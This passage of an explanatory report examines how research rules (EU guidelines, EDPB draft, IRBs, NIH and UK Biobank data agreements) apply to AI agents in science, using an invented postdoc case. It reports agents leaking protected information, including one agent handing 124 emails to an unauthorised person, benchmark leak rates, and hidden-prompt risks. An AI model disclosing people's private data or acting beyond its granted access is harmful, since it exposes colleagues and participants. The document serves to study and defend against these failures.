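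The living guidelines cover colleagues' material more fully than most IRB guidance. Under them, researchers should not upload their own or others' unpublished work to an external AI system without assurances that nobody will reuse it, for instance to train a model. Nor should they give these systems other people's personal data without consent, though according to a footnote another legal basis may suffice. Researchers should also tell third parties when they use these tools and explain how they protect the information they collect. The European Commission's notice of the revision, *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, lists guidance on third parties among the additions.

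For the postdoc, this would mean telling the partner university about the agent before letting it open their draft. The guidelines also ask funding applicants to explain how they will use generative AI in the proposed research, so her next proposal might have to mention the agent. They warn only funders about hidden prompts, a form of prompt injection, but the warning is just as relevant to researchers whose agents read their mail.

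The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) are a draft, adopted on 15 April. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026), the board took comments until 25 June. The draft matters because the GDPR gives scientific research some latitude, such as longer storage and easier reuse of data collected for another purpose. To decide what counts as research, the EDPB proposes six factors:

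- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- verifiable results and openness to criticism
- autonomy and independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways

A research group can presume that its project qualifies if the project meets all six, but otherwise has to justify the claim. The legal definition may still change, since EU lawmakers are negotiating one as part of a wider package of amendments. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026, argues for a definition based on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation.

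The draft extends the research provisions to ancillary work such as finding, extracting, filtering and labelling data, as long as it has a clear scientific objective. Much of what the postdoc's agent does to the genomic file would qualify. Searching her mailbox for the partners' list of variables might count as preparation for research, but opening an email thread about a student's sick leave has no scientific objective, so the ordinary data protection rules would apply to it in full.

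Those rules protect the student as much as any participant, because the GDPR, unlike the Common Rule, covers information about any identifiable person. Under the EDPB's draft, genetic profiles are personal data by default and count as anonymous only in exceptional circumstances, after a thorough analysis. Replacing names with codes may take the genome dataset outside an American IRB's jurisdiction, but would rarely take it outside European law. The EDPB seems to expect this difference to grow. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) reports that a further draft, from July, lists agentic AI among the technologies likely to make re-identification quicker and cheaper.

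A European group starts with a risk analysis or, where the law requires one, a data protection impact assessment. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, often the university, is responsible for choosing safeguards. The EDPB lists many, including secure processing environments, confidentiality duties for staff and contracts that prevent unauthorised transfers to third parties. It also lists ethics approval "when applicable", and includes it among the safeguards that may be particularly important for genetic data. National law can require more.

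*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026) notes that neither text tells ethics reviewers how to judge whether a proposed use of AI meets its requirements, and that the living guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders but not ethics committees. The newsletter has an interest in finding this gap because it recommends a review framework that its own publisher helped to develop, but readers can easily confirm from the guidelines that ethics committees are left out.

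### Colleagues fall outside ethics review

Research ethics review exists to protect participants. The postdoc is not conducting research *about* a co-author whose draft the agent reads, or about the student on sick leave. Under the Common Rule, this doesn't change with how private the material is or how badly the agent handles it. Michigan's form leads to the same result, because it treats a tool that drafts documents or summarises meetings as project support.

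In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash gave 124 emails to someone with no right to them. If this had happened in a working laboratory and none of the emails concerned a study participant, the group's IRB would probably have had no reason to review the agent beforehand. IT security might have reviewed it, but mainly to check whether the software and vendor were safe, and nobody would have been responsible for asking whether the people who wrote to that mailbox would mind.

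One argument for extending ethics review to such agents is that they can harm people who aren't research subjects. A leaked message about a colleague's illness may hurt more than a leaked questionnaire answer. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger populations affected by AI-driven decisions and data handling. The paper is about AI research in healthcare, and it proposes matching review to a project's maturity and potential human impact, not IRB review of email assistants. Its observation is still a reason to look beyond what happens to enrolled subjects. Ethics committees also have long experience, which security teams lack, in asking whether people understood and agreed to what someone does with their information. Washington's reinterpretation suggests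 that an institution can widen the scope of review without waiting for new federal rules.

One objection is that colleagues are usually in a better position than participants. Co-authors can ask what software the group uses, object, and take their draft elsewhere, whereas the people in the genomic dataset don't know that the postdoc exists. This argument is weaker for the student on sick leave, who has much less power than a co-author. Another objection is that an IRB approves a described procedure in advance, but a general-purpose agent gets different tasks every day. A committee that approved "assistance with correspondence" would know little about what the agent would actually do.

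IRBs' limited capacity may be the most serious obstacle. Eto and colleagues report that IRBs already struggle to keep pace with AI, which causes delays and gaps in risk assessment. The newsletter, which draws on experience in the field, describes a significant shortage of capacity and AI literacy. If every agent with access to a mailbox needed full IRB review, the committees would have less time for studies that could injure someone, and some researchers would stop asking for approval.

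On balance, the objections count against giving IRBs this work, but they don't justify leaving it undone. Colleagues need to know about the agent and have a real chance to keep their material out of it, and a research group can arrange both without a committee. A university could help with little effort by asking on its IT review form whose material the agent can open and whether those people have been told. The IRB already has authority over participants' details that turn up in the mail, and could ask about them on its existing form.

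### When nobody answers

A researcher who knows whom to ask may still not get a decision. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes an "authorization gap" between receiving access to an AI system and having the institution's permission to use it for the planned research. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied programmes that give researchers free or discounted seats, credits or computing time. Of 15 candidate programmes, ten met the inclusion criteria on 19 September 2026. AI companies ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran the other three.

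Lavinda had expected to find many hidden institutional requirements but found only three. Nine of the ten programmes stated explicit criteria for who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven did not state who was liable for use of the tool or for the people an awardee added to it.

The liability figure is a range because two separate model-assisted passes coded the documents and disagreed about whether giving someone administrative duties also makes that person liable. Agreement on this point was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.355, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Both passes coded the same five programmes as silent on liability, so five is the firmer figure. Lavinda also reports that eight or nine programmes set out no clear path from award to intended use without further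 institutional action. That total includes unclear cases, and the passes agreed even less on it than on liability, so it is poor evidence that eight or nine programmes actually obstruct researchers.

Computing centres hold account holders responsible for what an agent does on the cluster, as described earlier. But when a principal investigator adds students to a shared workspace, the programme that supplied the agent may not specify who is responsible for the students' use of it. The question is then left to the university's policy, which may not cover it either.

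The second part of the study follows one request at an unnamed US university. Lavinda, the principal investigator, had received a 25-seat workspace. University policy was that staff should contact IT services before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. The request described supervised use by student researchers, limited to public or non-restricted information, and asked what approval was needed. The system opened a ticket. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received no substantive reply or request for documents, and had not been told who would decide. The university had still not replied when the paper appeared.

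Eighteen days is not long for a university review, and staff may have been working on the request without any visible progress. Lavinda chose the case, took part in it and supplied the starting date, which the surviving screenshots do not show. The case shows that a researcher can follow a published policy and still get stuck, but a single case cannot show how often that happens. The ten programmes are mostly American, and their public terms may differ from their practice.

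Even so, Lavinda's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the numbers. A university that requires approval should publish where to apply, who decides, what evidence they need, which classes of data they permit, how long a reply should take and where to appeal. Without that information, the policy mostly restrains careful researchers, who need it least, while careless ones start without approval.

### Routing the postdoc's agent

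The postdoc can prepare one short description of the agent and adapt it for each body in the table. Michigan's questions are a reasonable template: what the system does, which data go in and come out, which companies receive them, who oversees it and what happens after an error. She should also list the accounts the agent can use and the external actions it can take, which university forms tend to omit.

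IT security and vendor review comes first, because later decisions may depend on it. Purdue requires approval of both the tool and its use, and Michigan asks that the IRB application mention any consultation with the security office. The reviewers need to know that the agent has connectors to her mailbox and repository, because approval of the same company's chatbot may not cover them.

She then asks the IRB for a decision on the analysis instead of judging herself that coded genomes don't need review. If the study already has approval, she asks whether using the agent requires an amendment. At a European university, she would also show the description to the data protection officer, who can advise whether the project needs an impact assessment.

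Meanwhile, the agent still has no access to the genomic file, because neither her IRB nor her IT department can extend the data provider's approval to the agent. The computing centre's rules determine whether the agent may submit jobs and whether it may do so unattended. The funder probably won't object to the rerun, but she should check the award's terms. The biosafety committee has nothing to review because there is no laboratory work.

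If one of these offices doesn't reply but the university has already approved the tool, she can start with a more limited agent that works on made-up data in one folder, with no mailbox and no access to the partners' files. That would let her test the analysis script, which is most of what she wanted the agent for.

The postdoc or her principal investigator has to ask the partner university's authors whether they mind the model company receiving their draft, because no body in the table will do so. IT review may establish that the company will not train on the text, and a contract may limit how long the company keeps it, but neither establishes whether the partners object.

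## Using an agent with participants' data held under an agreement

In the invented case, the postdoc's agent printed the first rows of the genomic file to check the column names. If its model runs in a company's data centre, the agent's next step sent those rows outside the university. The postdoc is an approved user of the dataset, but the company is not. Whether she has broken her agreement depends on whether showing data to an agent counts as disclosing it to someone the agreement does not name.

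Data use agreements control who gets the data, so the postdoc should start by finding out who can receive or keep a copy of what the agent reads. An agent does the job of statistical software, which reads every record in a dataset without anyone registering it as a user. But with a commercial model, the records go to an outside party, as they would with an outside consultant, who is a recipient even if he opens the file only to check the column names.

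### The NIH rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved users access to human genomic data under an agreement called the Data Use Certification. Its non-transferability clause forbids them to distribute the data, or anything derived from it, to any person or organisation not identified in their access request, unless NIH approves in writing. NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued on 28 March 2025, applies this clause to generative AI.

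Under the notice, a user who shares controlled-access data with a public AI tool, through a prompt or any other interface, breaches the clause. There is no exception for small extracts, so sharing only the first rows of a file is still a breach. There is also no exception for users who never saw the prompt, and users of agents usually don't see it.

The notice also covers models that approved users train on the data, and NIH treats these models, including their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as derivatives of the data. Users may keep developing generative models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must not keep it after the project closes. They can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial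 Intelligence Tools* (2025) attributes these rules to the risk that generative models will memorise and leak their training data. NIH described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause and asked for suggestions on better safeguards.

The postdoc's agent only reads the data, so it creates no such model. But if she asked it to train one and then publish the project's code, it could easily push the trained parameters to the repository along with the code.

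Saved conversations are a more immediate problem, because a transcript that contains genomic rows is a copy of them. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires people who build tools and repositories for controlled-access data to destroy all copies and derivatives at close-out, whatever the storage medium. The Data Use Certification has its own provision on destroying data. An agent that saves its conversations in the user's home directory, as Claude Code does, may leave records in files that nobody thinks to delete.

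In December, NIH (2025) published a broader draft policy, the Controlled-Access Data Policy, which would require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including genomic, proteomic and personal health data, with narrow exceptions. Institutions would have to protect these data throughout the data's life, even if they never shared the data through a repository. The draft's requirements do not mention AI tools, so the policy may not help much with agents.

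The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. NIH stopped taking comments on 18 March 2026 and has published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It has not yet adopted the policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November, so the draft has not replaced the March 2025 notice.

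### Public, contracted and local models

Under the NIH notice, the postdoc must not let a public tool, such as a chatbot that anyone can sign up for, read the genomic file. A paid personal account does not obviously change this, since the company is still not a party to the agreement.

A service under contract to the university is harder to classify. The notice gives "third party tools" as its example of public tools. Taken literally, that would include a model the university pays for. NIH's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of policy guidance, warns that researchers may unintentionally disclose data by sending it to any AI provider outside NIH, with no exception for providers under contract.

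Under other NIH texts, sending data to an outside computer isn't always a forbidden transfer. The developer terms require an outside partner to get its own approval to see the data, but NIH exempts cloud providers and other third-party IT systems. NIH also lets approved users send genotypes to certain imputation servers, which estimate genetic variants that a test did not measure. The draft policy describes one that encrypts its results and deletes the data after seven days, and NIH regards this as consistent with non-transferability.

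But NIH agreed to that server in advance and knew how it handled the data. A university's contract with an AI company may contain similar promises about security and deletion, but NIH is not a party to it. It is sensible to treat a model used under such a contract as a recipient of the data until NIH confirms otherwise in writing. The postdoc can send the data access committee the description of the agent that she prepared for her university, and add where the model runs and how long the company keeps prompts.

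Running a model on the university's own machines avoids the clearest breach, which is sending the records to an AI company, but the machines must still meet security requirements. According to COGR, an association of US research institutions, users must attest that the systems they use to access or store the data meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard. COGR describes the costs as substantial, particularly for institutions with no suitable secure environment. An ordinary shared cluster may not meet the standard, however carefully the postdoc sets up her agent.

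Even a local agent can disclose records through its other tools, for instance by pasting an error message containing a participant's data into a web search or copying rows into a memory file that other members of the group can read. Authors at the partner university can't receive individual records either unless they are approved users, even if they are close collaborators.

The postdoc can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the agent only made-up data and the dataset's published list of variables, and running the finished script herself where the agent has no access. She has to be careful about what she shows the agent afterwards, because error messages often include the row of data that caused the problem. This method is slower than letting the agent test and repair its own code, but it works with any model and doesn't require a ruling from NIH.

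### UK Biobank's rules

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 British volunteers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* calls the use of AI reasonable and inevitable but prohibits approved researchers from feeding participant-level data, meaning records about individual people, into a publicly available generative model, even indirectly or inadvertently. Posting the data on GitHub or a similar site also counts as a breach because others could then feed it to a model. The researcher is legally responsible for complying.

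The words "publicly available" leave the same uncertainty about contracted services as NIH's notice does. UK Biobank's material transfer agreement, its version of a data use agreement, is stricter. The *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* restates the agreement's rule that researchers must not share participant-level data, directly or indirectly, with any unauthorised third party. A model company would therefore need authorisation even if its service were not public.

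UK Biobank is more permissive than NIH about trained models. It lets researchers keep and license a model's architecture, but they must return the parameters that come from UK Biobank data. They may also give the trained model to others, unless it could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Any outputs must meet UK Biobank's minimum group sizes.

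This approach lets researchers share a model that produces only harmless summaries, whereas NIH's pause would restrict that model to approved users. Its weakness is that the researcher has to determine what the model could reveal, and may want to conclude that it could reveal nothing. An oversight committee reporting for UK Biobank (2026) saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model into reproducing participant-level data, and called for a faster review of this risk.

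### How UK Biobank data escaped

Researchers have repeatedly published UK Biobank records by accident. Journals often require authors to release their analysis code, and data can be released with it. A computational notebook, for example, saves the output of each command beside the code, so a researcher who printed ten records while testing may publish them with the code. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, which cites an investigation by the *Guardian*, UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices over datasets on GitHub. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates.

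The oversight committee traced the problem partly to old downloads. Before August 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions copy data to their own systems. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted the data after their agreements ended. Researchers who have the records on the same computer as their code can publish the records with the code by mistake. If the records stay on UK Biobank's own platform, researchers have much less data to publish this way.

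UK Biobank has since tightened its rules on publishing code. Researchers had to check their old repositories by 30 April 2026, and since then they have had to run an audit tool on new files before posting code on GitHub. UK Biobank also searches public repositories every day. A quick scan looks for participant identifiers in every version of every file, because deleting a file from a repository does not remove it from the repository's history. A group of AI agents then examines suspicious repositories, and people confirm the findings.

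On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that described data on all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the hospitals concerned reported that someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank had not fully explained the third case when it published its report on 1 June.

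The platform already prevented researchers from downloading the files UK Biobank supplied, but it let them download their own results. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records to export them as results, and no system checked what a results file contained. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. These conclusions depend heavily on the institutions' accounts, which UK Biobank could not independently verify.

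None of these sources attributes the GitHub exposures or the sale listings to an AI agent. The exposures came from researchers publishing code, and in at least two of the listings the data came through a borrowed account. But an agent can take the same steps faster. A researcher who publishes code once, at the end of a project, has an obvious time to check it. The postdoc's agent pushes code whenever a job finishes, so each run could publish a notebook or results file that she has not opened. A group can make the audit tool run automatically before every push, which is safer than relying on the agent to run it.

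An agent could probably use the postdoc's login to get onto the platform, just as people did with borrowed accounts. If it did, the data provider would again have approved one user while another did the work.

UK Biobank tells researchers to generate synthetic data from published summary statistics or by simulation, not from individual records. Shuffling participants' identifiers is not enough, because the other values still describe real people. An agent asked to "make a test file that looks like the real one" could well just shuffle the identifiers if it can open the original.

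### Sending the analysis to the data

Another approach is to let an agent direct an analysis of participants' records without ever receiving them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NVAITC AI Scientist*, describe a system that does this at China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan. A program called a broker stands between the agent and the patient records, and an analysis goes through these steps:

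1. A member of the research team describes the goal in a message on Telegram, a messaging service.
2. The agent drafts a specification of the patients to include, the variables to extract and the analysis to run.
3. The team approves the database query and the launch of the analysis.
4. The broker runs both inside the hospital's protected computing environment, in isolated containers. Only the broker can reach the raw records.
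5. The broker returns counts, numerical summaries, plots, quality checks and error reports, but no raw rows, linkable patient identifiers or free-text clinical notes.
6. The agent uses these results to draft a report, or to correct a failed job and submit it again.

The agent's model also runs on the institution's premises, and the system blocks outside network connections until a team member approves them. But the broker does more to prevent disclosure, because an agent that never receives individual records cannot put them in a prompt, a memory file or an email, even if it ignores its instructions.

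Huang and colleagues tested the system on a genome-wide association study of hypertension in 286,422 people. This type of study looks for genetic variants that are more common in people with high blood pressure than in people without it. The final analysis found the same main genetic regions as a separate analysis by experts, including one near the gene FGF5 that earlier studies had linked to blood pressure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this replicated known results.

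The most instructive part is a mistake in how the agent first defined hypertension. It classified people by their blood pressure readings, whereas the hospital's experts used diagnosis codes and prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. The team compared the two sets of labels and found that the agent had counted 3,950 people as hypertensive whom the experts had counted as healthy. At the team's request, the agent wrote a query to check these people's prescriptions, and only 125 had a record of taking a relevant drug. The team then told the agent to remove the others from the hypertension group and rerun the analysis.

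The agent's definition had some basis, since 74% of the disputed group had readings above the usual clinical thresholds, but the study needed a different one. Nothing in the software would have flagged the difference. Huang and colleagues found it by comparing the agent's labels with labels that experts had prepared independently. A group that adopts this design still needs people who are allowed to see the records, because an agent that sees only totals can't check whether a particular patient belongs in them.

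The paper's figures make it hard to tell how well the correction worked. It gives 109,782 cases and 176,640 controls as the experts' version of the cohort, but its table comparing the labels before the correction lists exactly those totals for the agent's labels. The paper reports 81,076 cases and 148,513 controls in the corrected cohort, but these match the numbers of people in the same table for whom the experts had no label. This may be a reporting error, but the counts do not support the claim that the corrected labels closely matched the experts'. The agreement on well-known genetic regions is also a fairly weak test, because analyses using two somewhat different definitions of hypertension could both find the strongest signals.

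Twelve of the paper's 17 authors work at NVIDIA, which developed the system and the model it uses, and the other five are affiliated with the hospital or its university. All of them have an interest in the system's success. Their validation compares queries, labels and genetic results with the experts' work. It shows that the arrangement can support a real study, but it provides much less evidence about whether someone could use the permitted outputs to learn about a single patient.

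### How two totals can reveal one person

Releasing only totals does not always protect individuals, because someone can subtract one total from another. Suppose that an agent sends a broker two requests about the participants at one clinic. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Request | People | People with a certain diagnosis | Mean systolic blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants at the clinic | 31 | 12 | 140 |
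| Participants at the clinic aged under 90 | 30 | 11 | 139 |
| What subtraction reveals | 1 | 1 | 170 |

Together, the answers show that the clinic has one participant aged 90 or over, that she has the diagnosis, and that her blood pressure is 170, although each answer looks harmless on its own. The blood pressure follows because a mean multiplied by the number of people gives the sum of their readings. The two sums are 31 × 140 = 4,340 and 30 × 139 = 4,170, which differ by 170. Anyone who knows which participant is that old can now learn her diagnosis and her blood pressure.

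This can happen without anyone planning it. If one participant withdraws from a study and the agent reruns the analysis, the totals before and after differ by that person's contribution. Withdrawals are routine, and UK Biobank had confirmed 158 of them within a month of announcing the sale listings. An agent that keeps correcting and resubmitting a failed job can also produce many nearly identical groups of participants in an afternoon, and its log will hold the results for all of them.

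The simplest output check is a minimum group size. If the broker refused any count below 10, it would stop a direct question about people over 90, but both requests in the table would pass. To catch them, the broker has to compare each new request with earlier ones and refuse it if its group differs from an earlier group by only a few people. It should compare the lists of people, which only it can access, because two differently worded requests may select almost the same group. Even this can miss a combination of three or more totals that isolates one person.

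Another check is to round the answers. With every count rounded to the nearest 5, both rows of the table would show 30 people and 10 diagnoses, and the subtraction would reveal nothing. Rounding the mean to a whole number also helps. If the means of 140 and 139 were rounded values, the missing person's reading could be anywhere from about 140 to 200. But rounding can fail when two counts fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the true numbers of diagnoses were 13 and 12, the broker would report 15 and 10, and anyone who knew that the groups differed by one person could infer that this person had the diagnosis.

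A stronger method, differential privacy, adds enough randomness to each answer that including or excluding any one person's data makes little difference to the chance of getting a particular result. Someone could average out the randomness by repeating a request many times, so the system also needs a limit, known as a privacy budget, on how much it reveals in total. An agent that explores by trial and error could quickly use up a budget that a person running a few planned analyses might never reach. The added randomness makes results less precise, especially for small groups such as patients with a rare disease.

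The hospital's broker returns row counts, counts of missing values and numerical summaries. That is enough for someone to learn about a participant by subtracting one query's results from another's. Huang and colleagues' default policy sorts outputs by type and does not mention comparing requests. The team's approval of each query provides some protection, but a reviewer would have to remember earlier queries to notice the problem.

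Plots need checking too. The paper includes a scatter plot of blood pressure for the 3,950 disputed patients, and such a plot normally shows one dot per person. Two unlabelled readings are unlikely to identify anyone, but a plot like this does not combine patients' data the way a total does.

UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April 2026 and decided not to reopen it until some form of output check was in place. It estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and it planned an automated system, partly based on AI, for early 2027. The system is mainly meant to stop files that contain individual records. That would make an export like the one in April much harder, but catching two revealing totals is a separate task.

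### Agreements that a program could check

Most data use agreements are written for people to read, so an agent's software can't directly determine what the postdoc has promised. The Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes "computable Data Use Agreements" that a program could check and enforce.

In their proposal, a researcher's agent sends a request for analysis to the institution that holds the data, with digital proof of its credentials. The institution's system compares the request with uses it has already approved, and the agreement automatically checks conditions such as ethical permission, insurance and payment. The institution's own agent then runs the analysis in a secure environment, with only the access the request needs, and shuts down afterwards. The results are reviewed before release, with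 differential privacy applied where appropriate. Some requests would also need a person's approval.

This resembles the Taiwanese system, except that the researcher and the data can belong to different institutions. It is still a proposal, and the hardest part may be deciding what counts as an approved use. A program can easily check a user's name or an expiry date, but determining whether rerunning an analysis with extra variables still falls within "research on the genetics of heart disease" is much harder, and data access committees exist partly to make that judgement. The institution's own agent would also work directly with the records, so the institution would still have to decide where that agent's model runs.

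A far simpler tool would have prevented the postdoc's mistake. Her agreement already lists who may receive the data. If the provider supplied that list in a form software could read, the harness could block any part of the file from going to a model whose operator was not listed.

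## Giving an agent access to colleagues' unpublished work and messages

No data use agreement covers the partner university's draft or most of what colleagues share with each other, such as grant plans, lab notebooks, chat messages and email. The partners sent the postdoc their draft so she could work on the joint paper, and they probably didn't consider that a program might read it too.

Researchers already treat permission to read unpublished work as separate from permission to pass it on. A co-author who receives a draft would normally ask before showing it to a friend in a competing laboratory, although this rule is unwritten. A researcher using an agent can easily pass a draft on without noticing.

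### The expectations that come with a draft

The theory of contextual integrity explains why sharing something with one person doesn't release it to everyone. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy requires people to gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness has not agreed to her employer hearing about it. *The danger of contextual integrity*, which criticizes the theory, grants that it can explain how someone keeps a privacy interest after confiding in a trusted third party.

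The theory describes any flow of information by five features. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper on privacy in AI agents, lists them as sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

| Feature | When the partners send the draft | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
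| Sender | The partner university's authors | The postdoc, through her agent |
| Recipient | The postdoc | The model provider, and anyone who can open the agent's notes |
| Data subject | The authors and their work | The same |
| Information type | An unpublished draft | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for work on the joint paper | The provider's terms of service or contract |

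The draft now reaches a company the partners did not choose, on terms they have not seen. Under contextual integrity, the postdoc's right to read the draft does not by itself make it acceptable to share it with that company.

Nissenbaum's theory fits a draft less well than a medical record. She was writing about the surveillance of people, whereas researchers who share a draft mainly risk losing priority, or control over when others see their results. But they share it with similar expectations, and the same five features show what the agent changes. The theory also relies on existing norms, which is a harder problem because researchers have barely begun to form any about agents.

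### What researchers do with their own documents

Some evidence on those norms comes from *OMAKASE* (Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues, 2026), a study of a research assistant of the same name. The assistant reads a researcher's project document, infers which questions matter at that stage, sends them to a literature search system and returns suggestions. Forty-two researchers took part over three rounds of testing.

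When the team recruited for the last round, some interested researchers said their organisations prohibited them from sharing research documents externally. A participant in the first round did not want to give an agent access to a working document, mainly for privacy reasons. The study can't establish how common such objections are, because the paper doesn't report the size of the first group and participants in the later rounds had agreed to hand over a document.

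It also shows why others will want to grant access. Participants rated the suggestions 6.0 out of 7 for offering concrete actions, compared with 4.2 for a section of the search system's report. They didn't want to write a special document for the assistant, and half of the 28 people in the first round never edited the one they had. Some suggested that the assistant use material they already kept, such as project briefs, meeting slides and shared notes.

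Colleagues' unpublished work and messages are the material most likely to contain other people's ideas. In the Omakase paper's usage example, a researcher starts a project with colleagues, creates a document for it and gives the system permission to read it. The example has no step in which the colleagues agree. The system can also disclose information without sending out a whole document, since a search query specific enough to be useful may reveal to an outside service what the project is about.

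In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, a neuroscience group leader describes writing a laboratory policy. The group agreed not to share participants' data with AI tools and to give agents only the folders they need. It also warned members about hidden instructions in documents. These rules are sensible, but the article doesn't mention any for drafts from other laboratories. A folder that an agent needs may still contain work whose authors would object to the agent reading it.

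The group leader also warns that "whatever we all quietly start doing will soon be the norm." This is awkward for contextual integrity because, if norms follow practice, researchers who give agents their colleagues' drafts without asking may eventually make it acceptable. That is a good reason to settle the matter openly. A report on a 2026 symposium by PrivaCI, a group devoted to contextual integrity, similarly treats privacy as a matter of social norms and governance as well as individual preference.

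### The comparison with email and cloud drives

The postdoc might reply that one more company should make little difference, because the partners already trust outside companies with their draft. They sent it through an email provider and may keep it on a cloud drive.

The reply is partly right. A model provider whose contract with the university forbids training on the text and limits its storage may handle it as carefully as the mail host does, and the two are sometimes the same company. If the agent reads one page, answers a question and keeps nothing, it adds little to the risk the partners already took by sending the email.

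But the partners chose to email the draft, and they knew roughly how a mail host would store it and deliver it to the people they named. An agent may use the draft to write something else, and put a sentence from it into a search, a report or an email to a third person. The postdoc can't infer from the partners' acceptance of the mail host whether they would accept that.

It may not even show that they made an informed choice about the mail host. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that asking people to agree to privacy notices is fundamentally flawed because it assumes they can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Nissenbaum would instead set rules for each context on what a company may collect and who it may share that information with. The same criticism applies to any consent the postdoc obtains. If she tells the partners only that her group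 "uses AI tools" and they don't object, they have agreed to very little.

An agent that reads a researcher's mail is more like a human assistant than a mail host. Many senior researchers have an assistant who reads their mail, and correspondents rarely mind because they expect the assistant to know what not to repeat. Whether a colleague should accept an agent in that role depends partly on whether it is as discreet, which several teams have tested.

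### Whether agents keep one person's information from another

The largest of these tests, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 936 office tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent for an email updating a hiring manager on a job candidate. The agent found a background check that mentioned an old misdemeanour and included it in the email. The team designed every task so that an agent could complete it without disclosing anything protected.

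The 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, completed 94% to 99% of the tasks. The share of tasks in which an agent leaked at least one protected detail ranged from 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit). When the team ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

These rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would leak in an ordinary week, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. They also had a language model reword the requests to make disclosure more likely, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing or exact quotations. But none of the requests asked for the protected details. The postdoc's instruction to "let the co-authors know" is just as open-ended, and people often give instructions like it.

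The differences between agents are more useful than the leak rates themselves. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, 11 points more than in Claude Code, so the leak rate depends on the harness as well as the model. *Capable but Careless* (2026), an earlier test of agents that operate a computer, includes two scenarios where other agents leaked but Claude Opus 4.7 completed the task without leaking, which shows that these tasks did not require a leak.

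In Guo and colleagues' test, agents were best at protecting information that looks sensitive. They leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US Social Security numbers, but 85% of personal preferences and 76% of booking details. An unpublished idea has no standard format that marks it as confidential, so agents would probably treat it more like a preference than a card number, although Guo and colleagues do not report on this.

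Agents have more trouble protecting sensitive information in group chats than in private exchanges. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, wrote 562 artificial workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one member of a team. The assistant has notes from that person's private conversations, which contain both useful facts, such as when the person can travel, and the sensitive reasons behind them. In one comparison, the researchers told each model which people should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 still disclosed it in 14% of private exchanges and 27% of group chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Six of the seven models disclosed it more often in group chats.

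The five small open models disclosed private details in 57% to 70% of the group chats. These models are now more than a year old, but the result suggests that a group that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its drafts from a model company may disclose more among its own members.

Leakage also depends on the recipient's position. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in company workflows, found that agents leaked significantly more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. In the postdoc's case, the agent might be more likely to reveal the student's sick leave to the principal investigator than to a stranger, and telling the principal investigator could hurt the student more.

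The evidence is less clear on whether longer use increases leaks. Guo and colleagues found only slightly more leakage in tasks with more steps than in short ones. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested 26 models and found that privacy violations increased as exchanges with several users went on. The two results are compatible if the risk comes from people's repeated requests rather than the number of files an agent opens.

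These results would be unacceptable from a human assistant. The tests are harsh, and the best agents do clearly better than the rest, but colleagues can't yet rely on an agent to withhold what it shouldn't repeat, so it is safer not to give it access to their unpublished work and messages.

### What persistent memory adds

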